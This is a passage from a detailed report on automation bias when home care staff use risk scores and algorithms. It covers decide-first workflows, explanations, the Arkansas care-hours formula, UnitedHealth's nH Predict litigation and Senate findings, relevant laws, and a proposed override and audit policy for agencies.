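An agency that hides unreliable scores should therefore put those patients on a separate list, with the reason each score is missing and a task for staff. A message such as "No score: last assessment five weeks ago. Read the notes or call by Thursday" is harder to mistake for good news than an empty box. Nobody seems to have tested such wording, and judging by the knowledge check, explaining the blank may not be enough. A deadline for each patient would help even if staff misread the message.

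### Deciding before seeing the score

In another arrangement, staff see every score, but only after they have recorded their own judgement. This is meant to keep a nurse who has already written "worried" from dropping her concern because the screen shows a 4% risk.

People can still be misled by bad advice after writing down their own judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

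Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of GPs who estimated patients' cancer risk and then saw an AI's figure. On average, the GPs moved about 54% of the way towards it. At that rate, a GP who began at 4% and saw 14% would have ended at about 9%. Moving halfway can be sensible when the advice is good and independent of one's own view, but it also means that a badly wrong score can greatly distort a nurse's judgement, even if she formed it before seeing the score.

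Everyone in the pathology experiment decided before seeing the advice, so it can't show whether deciding first helped. According to more direct research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding advice or making people commit to an answer before they see it reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three methods of this kind failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. That failure is relevant here because predicting whether a person will become violent is closer to a care manager's task than counting cells is.

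Some evidence also supports showing the case and the AI's output together. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed over to the other. A nurse who records her view and then weighs it against the score also considers both, so deciding first isn't quite the same as a handover. Still, the result suggests that keeping people and software apart can reduce accuracy.

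Both sets of findings can be right. Experiments on automation bias measure what happens when the advice is wrong, while most studies of teamwork report average performance, which also includes the cases where the advice is right. The invented figures below show how the better arrangement can depend on the tool.

| | Nurse correct when tool is right | Nurse correct when tool is wrong | Overall, tool right 85% of the time | Overall, tool right 75% of the time |
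|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the score at once | 90% | 40% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Decides first | 85% | 60% | 81.3% | 78.8% |

A nurse who decides before seeing the tool's output is less likely to follow it, whether the output is right or wrong. With these numbers, deciding first raises her overall accuracy only if the tool is right less than 80% of the time. With a better tool, it could still be safer if it prevents missed emergencies and adds only needless phone calls.

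### A trial that compared the two orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. It gave 70 doctors up to six written cases each and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, then read the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Both groups could also see a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

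Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who answered before seeing it averaged 75% on their own and 82% afterward. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance (P=.22), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most (P=.026).

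The trial therefore gives some support to the 52-study analysis, but it doesn't support the idea that deciding first improves average performance. It is a poor test of over-reliance, though, because the AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided doctors, so relying on it usually helped. A nurse has much less reason to defer to a home care score with an AUC between 0.6 and 0.8.

Having doctors decide first also makes over-reliance visible. In the group that did so, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors read the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The same count is impossible for the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first, because they recorded no earlier judgement to compare. This is a strong practical reason for an agency to ask for the nurse's rating before showing the score. Even if doing so changes no decisions, the agency can find out how often nurses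 abandon a correct judgement after seeing a score.

The nurse's rating should stay out of the tool, however. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answers, despite instructions to ignore them, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. An ordinary risk score has no tendency to agree with its user, but one that reads free-text notes could reflect a worry the nurse wrote down and so appear to confirm it. Storing the rating in a separate field that the score can't read would prevent this.

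Committing to an answer first doesn't seem to make people too stubborn to use good advice. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, had five junior specialists diagnose difficult hormone disorders and then review an AI's suggestions. When a specialist's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI disagreed with it, the specialist corrected it between 35% and 47% of the time. The AI's first choice was right in only 57% of all the cases, so some of the uncorrected errors probably weren't due to specialists ignoring good advice.

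### Explanations

There is only weak evidence that showing staff why a score is high helps them tell when it is wrong, although vendors often present such explanations as the answer to over-trust. In a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and several of the same colleagues showed clinicians written cases with predictions from deliberately biased models. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased predictions made diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Highlighting the relevant data had not protected the Ohio State participants either.

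Explanations may add little even when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when an image also showed what had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the image was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more positive result, but that study included only correct advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice would raise accuracy in such a test but could do harm when the advice is wrong.

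*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found contradictory results on almost every kind of explanation. It also reports that overloaded users tend either to accept the AI's answer or to stop using the AI, so a longer explanation can make matters worse.

*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less work than solving the problem unaided. A home care nurse can check "Weight up 2 kg since Tuesday" by asking the patient to step on the scale again, but to check "Functional status: 31% contribution" she would have to reassess the patient.

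Explanations of low risk scores are harder to check than explanations of high ones. The software can list the reassuring data it used, but it can't list a fall that no one recorded. Showing reviewers the date of the newest data behind a low score may help them more than a list of reasons.

### Showing uncertainty

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, recommend screens that show uncertainty and help users verify the output. They base this on a review of trials, not on an experiment with such screens. The nearest evidence comes from Jabbour's experiment, which hid scores and showed the message "the model defers to you", an extreme way of expressing doubt. The message changed both the number and the kind of mistakes clinicians made, and showing a wide range around a risk score might do the same.

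There is still a good argument for showing how much a score could change with fresh information. Two patients might each have a score of 4% for their risk of going to hospital. A nurse saw the first yesterday, and his risk is about 4%. The second patient's score comes from an old assessment. Nine in ten patients like her are still stable and have a 2% risk, but one in ten has begun to decline and has a 22% risk, so the average is also 4%.

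If the care manager had to decide on a visit without learning anything more, she should treat the two patients alike. But she can phone first, and a call is much more useful for the second patient because it may reveal which group that patient belongs to. If the agency visits anyone with a risk above 10%, the answer would affect whether a nurse visits. A label such as "4%, based on data from five weeks ago" would make this clearer to the care manager than a statistical range, though an agency would have to test whether staff act on it.

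### Checking with the patient

Explanations and uncertainty displays help staff judge the tool, while a phone call gives them evidence about the patient that the tool doesn't have. A call can therefore catch errors that staff couldn't find by studying the score. This reasoning is the main argument for making the call compulsory, as no experiment seems to have measured how well a compulsory call protects against a wrong risk score.

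Calling the patient is only a partial check, because patients often say they are fine. Suppose a call picks up a problem in 70% of patients who will be hospitalized and raises a false concern in 10% of those who won't. For a patient with a 4% risk, a worrying call would raise the estimate to about 23%, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 1.4%. These numbers are invented, but a nurse can learn more from even a fairly unreliable call than from many risk scores.

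The call also has to be independent of the risk score. A nurse who has just read "low risk" may ask "Everything all right?" and accept a yes. A short set of fixed questions about food, sleep, breathing and medicines would reduce the score's influence on the conversation. Better still, a colleague who hasn't seen the score could make the call, if staffing allows.

The form should not make disagreeing with the score more work than agreeing. *SimClinician* (2025), a computer simulation of psychologists using AI, found that requiring one extra confirmation click to depart from a recommendation pushed decisions towards the AI. Its simulated users behaved as the researchers had programmed them to, so this is only a prediction about real people. Still, many systems require a written reason only for an override, and a busy nurse can avoid writing one by accepting the score.

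### One patient, from first rating to audit

The procedure proposed below combines these arrangements. Nobody has tested it, and most of the research behind it comes from outside home care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most were about interpreting diagnostic tests and that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

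On Tuesday a care manager opens the record of a 79-year-old man with diabetes and a healing foot ulcer. The software hides his risk score. She reads his aide's note from Monday, which reports that he slept in his chair and refused a wash. She rates her concern at 6 out of 10 and selects "call".

The software then shows a 4% risk of hospital admission in the next 14 days, just under the agency's 5% threshold for a call. Her choice to call differs from the score, so she must enter a reason before she can go on. She would also have to enter one if she had chosen "no call" and the score were 30%. The requirement applies whether or not she plans to change her choice. She selects "score lacks recent information" because the score is based on an assessment from four weeks ago and doesn't take aides' notes into account.

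The agency's rule is to phone if either the nurse or the score gives cause for concern. In this case the arithmetic also supports a call. A 4% risk means odds of 24 to 1 against an admission, and the 5% threshold means odds of 19 to 1. The aide's news would therefore raise the risk to the threshold if it were only about 1.3 times as likely in a deteriorating patient as in a stable one.

The man says he is fine. The care manager goes through the fixed questions anyway, and when she asks about his foot, he mentions that his sock has been damp since Sunday. She books a nurse for that afternoon and records the call, the decision and the time of the visit. Her original rating stays in the record, and she can't edit it. The nurse finds an early infection, and his doctor prescribes antibiotics.

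If nurses must rate a patient before they can see the automated score, urgent alerts, such as one for very low oxygen, should still appear immediately. Holding these alerts back would only delay the nurse's response.

The rule fails when the nurse and the score both miss a patient's risk, because nobody calls. An audit has to look for those patients separately. One way is for the agency to check every hospital admission of a patient whom neither the nurse nor the score had flagged, and find out what information was available beforehand. This finds the most serious misses efficiently, but it doesn't find patients who are getting steadily worse at home.

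To estimate how many problems both the nurse and the score miss, an agency can draw a random sample of patients whom neither has flagged. A second nurse, who can't see the score or the first nurse's rating, reads each patient's record and phones the patient. An agency with 400 patients that did 15 of these reviews a week would complete 195 in three months. If reviewers found six patients with a problem that needed action, the estimated rate would be about 3%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 7%. At a rate of 3%, if 350 patients had no flag at any one time, about ten of them would have a problem nobody was dealing with.

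The agency needs the random sample to estimate the overall rate of missed patients. It could add some patients who live alone or have old assessments, since they are more likely to have been missed. It should also review every case in which the nurse wanted to call, the score was low and no call followed. There should be no such cases, and a growing number would be an early sign of over-trust.

### Staff time for 80 patients

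A care manager with 80 patients, each rated once a week, might spend the following amounts of time on review. The counts and minutes are assumptions, though two minutes per rating is about what clinicians in Jabbour's study took for a whole case.

| Task | Number a week | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read recent notes and rate the patient | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| See the score and record a decision | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
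| Give a reason for a difference | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Phone the patient | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Review a colleague's unflagged patients | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| Look back at an unflagged admission | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | | | 432 |

That is a little over seven hours. If the care manager already makes about ten calls a day, the 20 calls can replace some of those, leaving around four and a half hours of new work, or 54 minutes a day. Five care managers would together need more than half of an extra full-time post. If reading the notes took four minutes per patient instead of two, each care manager would have just over seven hours of new work.

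The software is unlikely to save enough time to offset the time this review takes. Wang and colleagues pooled three studies of clinicians working with language models and found no overall time saving, although the estimate was very imprecise and risk scores are a different kind of tool.

An agency that can't spare the time could hide the score for a random quarter of patients each week. If staff handled the rest as they do now, rating and recording would take about 50 minutes instead of 200. That would be enough to measure how often scores change nurses' minds, but the other three-quarters of patients wouldn't have the protection of a nurse judging their risk before seeing the score. Rating every patient every two weeks would save 100 minutes a week and give them all some of that protection, but a decline could go unnoticed for longer.

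The ratings can also become less useful over time. A nurse who saw a patient's 4% risk score last week may remember it when she rates the same patient this week, so her rating is no longer fully independent of the score. A tired nurse may enter a 3 for everyone. If a nurse's ratings hardly vary, or no longer differ between patients who go to hospital and those who don't, they no longer give the agency a useful second opinion.

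## When staff are expected to follow the algorithm

A nurse's judgement protects a patient only if her employer lets her act on it. In 2016, Arkansas stopped letting its nurses decide patients' weekly hours of home care and used an algorithm instead. At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company that manages care after a hospital stay, staff could depart from an algorithm's forecasts but, according to journalists, risked their jobs if they did. UnitedHealth says the forecasts are only a guide, and no court has yet ruled on that claim.

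### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

ARChoices, an Arkansas Medicaid programme, pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing for people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. It served around 8,000 people in 2017. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by lawyers who represented some recipients, explains how the assessment changed. Until 2013, a state nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and decided the hours. From 2013 she asked more than 280 questions but still decided the hours. From 2016 she still asked the questions, but a set of formulas called Resource Utilization Groups put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

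The nurse still chose the answers, but she didn't know what effect they would have. The assessment scores daily tasks from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Suppose one group gets 24 hours a week and the next gets 32, and a woman qualifies for the higher group only if she scores at least 4 for help with getting on and off the toilet. A nurse hesitating between 3 and 4 would decide whether the woman got another eight hours of care a week without realising it. The nurse could not raise the total if she thought it was too low.

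The state had a reasonable argument for the change, because two nurses can give people with the same needs different hours. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, also approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. CMS later refused to let nurses allocate the hours instead. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an official who wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

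But a consistent formula is fair only if the hours for each group are right, and this was hard to check. Legal Aid reports that the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set the hours. The director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

### Errors, cuts and court rulings

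In a federal trial in 2016, the department's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems, and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. An assessor's answer could also be accurate but misleading, as when one assessor recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated.

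A nurse with authority over the hours could have corrected such a mistake for the person in front of her. She would have been less likely to notice a coding error that affected hundreds of people, so the state also needed to test the software.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, both lost hours of care in 2016, according to Marshall's *Order*, a federal court ruling in their case. Lecher also described Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

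A department review in May 2016 found that 47% of people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. Seven people who sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That average should not be applied to everyone who lost hours, because people with larger cuts had more reason to sue. The department did not publish the average cut, or the average increase for people who gained hours.

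The state courts ruled mainly on how the department had introduced the algorithm. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld a temporary order protecting the seven claimants' hours (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given proper public notice and barred it from using the algorithm until it adopted a valid rule.

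Three days later, a legislative subcommittee cleared the way for the department to keep using the tool (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Care-hours algorithm favored*, 2018). The department adopted an emergency rule, and Griffen held the department in contempt. The Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to two, finding that the rule complied with Griffen's order (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt of court order*). The claimants had won on the issue of public notice, which did not restore nurses' say over the hours.

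In Arkansas, nurses may have seen that a person needed more help, but they had no power to provide it. Automation bias therefore doesn't explain what happened there, and training nurses to question the algorithm would not have changed the outcome.

### What nH Predict forecasts

naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, mostly concerns patients in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation after hospital. Its forecasts also affect home care, because staff use them to plan when patients go home and what help they will need there. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT investigated the tool in a series reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. They report that it uses details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million patients. It then forecasts the length of stay and a discharge date.

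In 2019 the algorithm forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes showed that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment.

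Walter's case shows that a doctor can make the formal decision and still cite the algorithm's estimate as a reason. It is weak evidence about UnitedHealth's later practice, because the insurer was Security Health Plan and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict's forecast to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies for care.

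Those review dates complicate the evidence. If a coordinator schedules a review for the 17th day because the forecast is 16.6 days, some denials will come that day whether the doctor follows the forecast or ignores it. A better test would be how often reviews held near the forecast date extend care for patients who still clearly need it.

### A target of 1%

STAT reported that naviHealth wanted patients' stays to match the forecasts closely. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the reporters' own summary, says the overall target was to keep stays within 1% of the projected days and that employees were pressured to comply or face termination. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that internal documents set that target for 2023. No court has tested these journalists' findings.

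A 1% target could be a sensible check on the forecasts for a whole company. If the forecasts are right on average, the stays of 100,000 patients should add up to almost exactly the forecast total. One coordinator would find the same target very hard to meet honestly.

Suppose she has 20 patients with an average forecast of 17 days, and their stays typically differ from the forecast by about eight days because people recover at different speeds. Her margin is 1% of 17 days, or about four hours per patient. Even if the forecasts are right on average and every patient stays only as long as necessary, her average will be within that margin only about 8% of the time. Halving the variation raises this to about 15%. One patient who needs an extra week can put her over the limit, unless another patient leaves early.

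The coordinator may still have the authority to approve more days. But if her job depends on the target, she has a reason to refer the case to a doctor instead, and the doctor can deny it. Each could then feel the other was responsible for the decision.

### What the Senate investigation found

*Refusal of Recovery*, a 2024 report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three large insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The table shows denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities.

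| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's rate rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for the company. But Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, and its rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019, so using naviHealth doesn't seem to be enough to cause a large rise. The table covers requests for admission, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when payment for a stay ends.

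One naviHealth presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions. The investigators also found that a different UnitedHealthcare tool had increased denials in testing. According to minutes, the increase came from evidence that reviewers had previously missed. The tool may have corrected mistakes or steered reviewers towards reasons to refuse.

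The subcommittee warned that staff might feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations. It did not establish that nH Predict caused wrongful denials, but it found the denial rates troubling whether software or human discretion was responsible.

### Why "90% wrong" is not the error rate

The widely quoted "90% error rate" for the algorithm comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The suit bases the figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is about two appeals per 1,000 denials, so the reversal rate is very weak evidence of how many of the other 998 were wrong.

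Better figures come from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests to 19 companies for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The companies denied 12% of requests, patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

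For every 1,000 denials, that makes 180 appeals and 171 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong also depends on how many of the 820 unappealed denials were wrong. The table treats every reversed denial as wrong and every upheld one as right.

| Share of the 820 that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 17% |
| Half the rate among appealed denials | 561 | 56% |
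| The same rate as among appealed denials | 950 | 95% |

Even the lowest figure is worrying, because it means the companies reversed at least one denial in six. But the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Some have an unusually strong case or a persistent relative. Holly Hennessy told STAT she made about 100 phone calls after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her mother's nursing home. Other people may have an equally strong case but be too ill to appeal. Appealing can also be risky. In Arkansas, people who kept their hours during an appeal could owe the state for the care if they lost.

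An insurer may reverse a reasonable first decision after receiving new records. A failed appeal also doesn't show that the first decision was right. Hennessy's mother lost her first two appeals before a judge ordered full payment. Reversal rates also vary by type of care. The American Hospital Association reported rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

None of these percentages measures the accuracy of nH Predict. Even if a forecast of 17 days is right for the average patient, it can be wrong to stop paying for a particular patient's care on day 17.

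### Where the lawsuit stands

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, is among those who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

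The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors involved. It does not have to hand over the source code. The magistrate judge postponed the question of whether the tool determines coverage.

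UnitedHealth has since sought to add a late defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which can block claims about prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs, who oppose this, want compensation partly for premiums they say were too high for the service they received, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The staff records could show whether the reported targets existed and how managers used them. But the contract question is narrower than the question of over-trust. A doctor who signs a denial after glancing at the forecast has arguably made the decision, even with no real chance to disagree.

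### How pressure works without an order

An organisation can make disagreement with an algorithm rare by leaving staff too little time for it. Senate investigators found that CVS expected one group of requests to grow by 16% in 2019 while the team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. That is 28% more requests per person, though CVS was also developing software to approve some automatically. UnitedHealthcare's committee heard that a tool that points reviewers to relevant evidence had cut review times by six to ten minutes. This is harmless if the tool finds everything important, but a reviewer who checks only the evidence it highlights won't find what it missed.

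A reader who described working as a nurse reviewer for UnitedHealthcare commented anonymously under the HEALTH CARE un-covered article. The commenter recalled finding in 2024 that a machine had taken less than a minute to deny an 80-year-old woman a place in a nursing facility, with no reason on file. According to the comment, the woman went home, fell and broke her arm. Nobody has verified this account, and it contradicts the company's statement that only physicians deny care.

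Paperwork, like a shortage of time, can lead staff to follow the algorithm even when they disagree with it. Suppose a care manager gets 40 recommendations a day and disagrees with ten. If accepting one takes a click and rejecting one takes a six-minute note, rejecting all ten takes her an hour.

Fear of blame may be harder to remove. A nurse might work with an alert that is right one time in ten, under a policy of sending the patient to the emergency department whenever it fires. If she overrides an alert, she has a 10% chance of being wrong and would be held responsible. If she always complies, nine in ten of these patients make a needless trip, but nobody blames her because she followed the policy. She might comply every time without trusting the alert at all, and to an agency that looked only at her decisions, this would look like automation bias.

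Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse whose hospital's software flagged a dialysis patient for sepsis, described this kind of pressure to the Associated Press in 2025. When he raised his concern, the supervising nurse told him to follow the standard protocol. The patient received a slower infusion only after a doctor stepped in. Hart had time to examine her and knew enough to spot the danger, but he needed someone with more authority to agree with him. Home care nurses often have no doctor nearby. The Canadian community nurses surveyed earlier also worried about being blamed for accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one.

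These accounts show how pressure can arise but not how common it is, because nurses are more likely to tell a reporter about an alert they rightly resisted than about one they wrongly ignored.

### What the law requires

To disagree with an algorithm, staff need enough time to look at the case, information about the patient and the tool, and authority to act on what they find. Legislators and regulators have mostly focused on information and authority.

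Medicare's rule is the most relevant to nH Predict. In a February 2024 memo, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers that AI could help predict a patient's length of stay but that decisions about medical necessity must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. A clinician with suitable expertise must also review any denial on medical grounds. This gives the reviewer a legal reason to give the patient's notes more weight than the forecast. But the Senate investigators point out that CMS didn't explain how insurers should keep the forecast from influencing the reviewer. The rule sets no minimum time for a review and does not ban targets like the one STAT reported.

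In Arkansas, by contrast, CMS had told the state that it could not use nurses' discretion to set hours. The programmes are different, and a state can use a formula as a starting point while still considering each person's circumstances. To do so, it needs a way to correct the formula's result, which the nurses in Arkansas did not have.

Several states now require a clinician to make any decision to deny care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Any AI tool must use the patient's own clinical history and can't rely solely on group data. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial and use independent medical judgement.

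These laws give the reviewer formal authority, and California's also deals with information. Neither guarantees her a minimum amount of time or protects her from having to meet a target. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so the state laws would probably not have helped Lokken. They also apply to denials by insurers, and a home care agency that leaves a low-scoring patient off its call list hasn't formally denied anything.

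A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from the FDA's medical device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on its advice. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers explain the software's data, logic and testing in plain language. It also recognises that clinicians may not have time to review the basis of urgent advice.

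This could help a home care nurse get better information about a risk score, but it governs what the developer supplies, and her agency could still give her only 30 seconds to read it. The same law excludes much administrative software, including tools that determine eligibility for benefits, so the FDA probably couldn't regulate the Arkansas formula. STAT noted that insurers' algorithms don't get the scrutiny the FDA gives to tools that doctors use for diagnosis.

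Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing over-trust directly. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to give those people the necessary training, authority and support. A rule forbidding staff to override a high-risk system would be hard to reconcile with these duties. Support could reasonably include time for oversight, though the Act does not specify any.

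Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, given that doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still did worse when its advice was wrong. The duties also don't begin until December 2027 for listed uses, such as public decisions about benefits and healthcare services, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. They might not cover a formula like the one in Arkansas, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

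### An override policy for an agency

None of these laws guarantees staff enough time to disagree with the score, so an agency has to provide it. It can start by banning individual targets for agreement, including informal ones in performance reviews. Managers can still track agreement across the agency to check for problems with the tool.

The policy should also make it easier to add care than to take it away. A nurse who thinks a low score is wrong could book a call or a visit at once. If a nurse objects to a reduction in care based on a score or formula, the existing care would continue until a second clinician had spoken to the patient. This would cost money, and some patients would keep visits they no longer needed, but an unnecessary visit is easier to correct than the harm done when a patient falls while alone.

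To reduce fear of blame, managers could look for wrong acceptances as often as wrong overrides. Suppose staff followed 180 recommendations and overrode 20 in one month, and a reviewer looks only at the 20 overrides. If five were wrong, staff will learn that overriding gets them into trouble. Also reviewing 20 of the accepted recommendations might uncover as many mistakes, and would show staff that they are accountable for following the tool too.

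Nobody seems to have tested a policy like this in home care. An agency could try it with one team, count the extra visits and the minutes spent on overrides, and adjust caseloads before extending it to other teams. If the second clinician hasn't reached a decision by the day of the next planned visit, the visit should go ahead.
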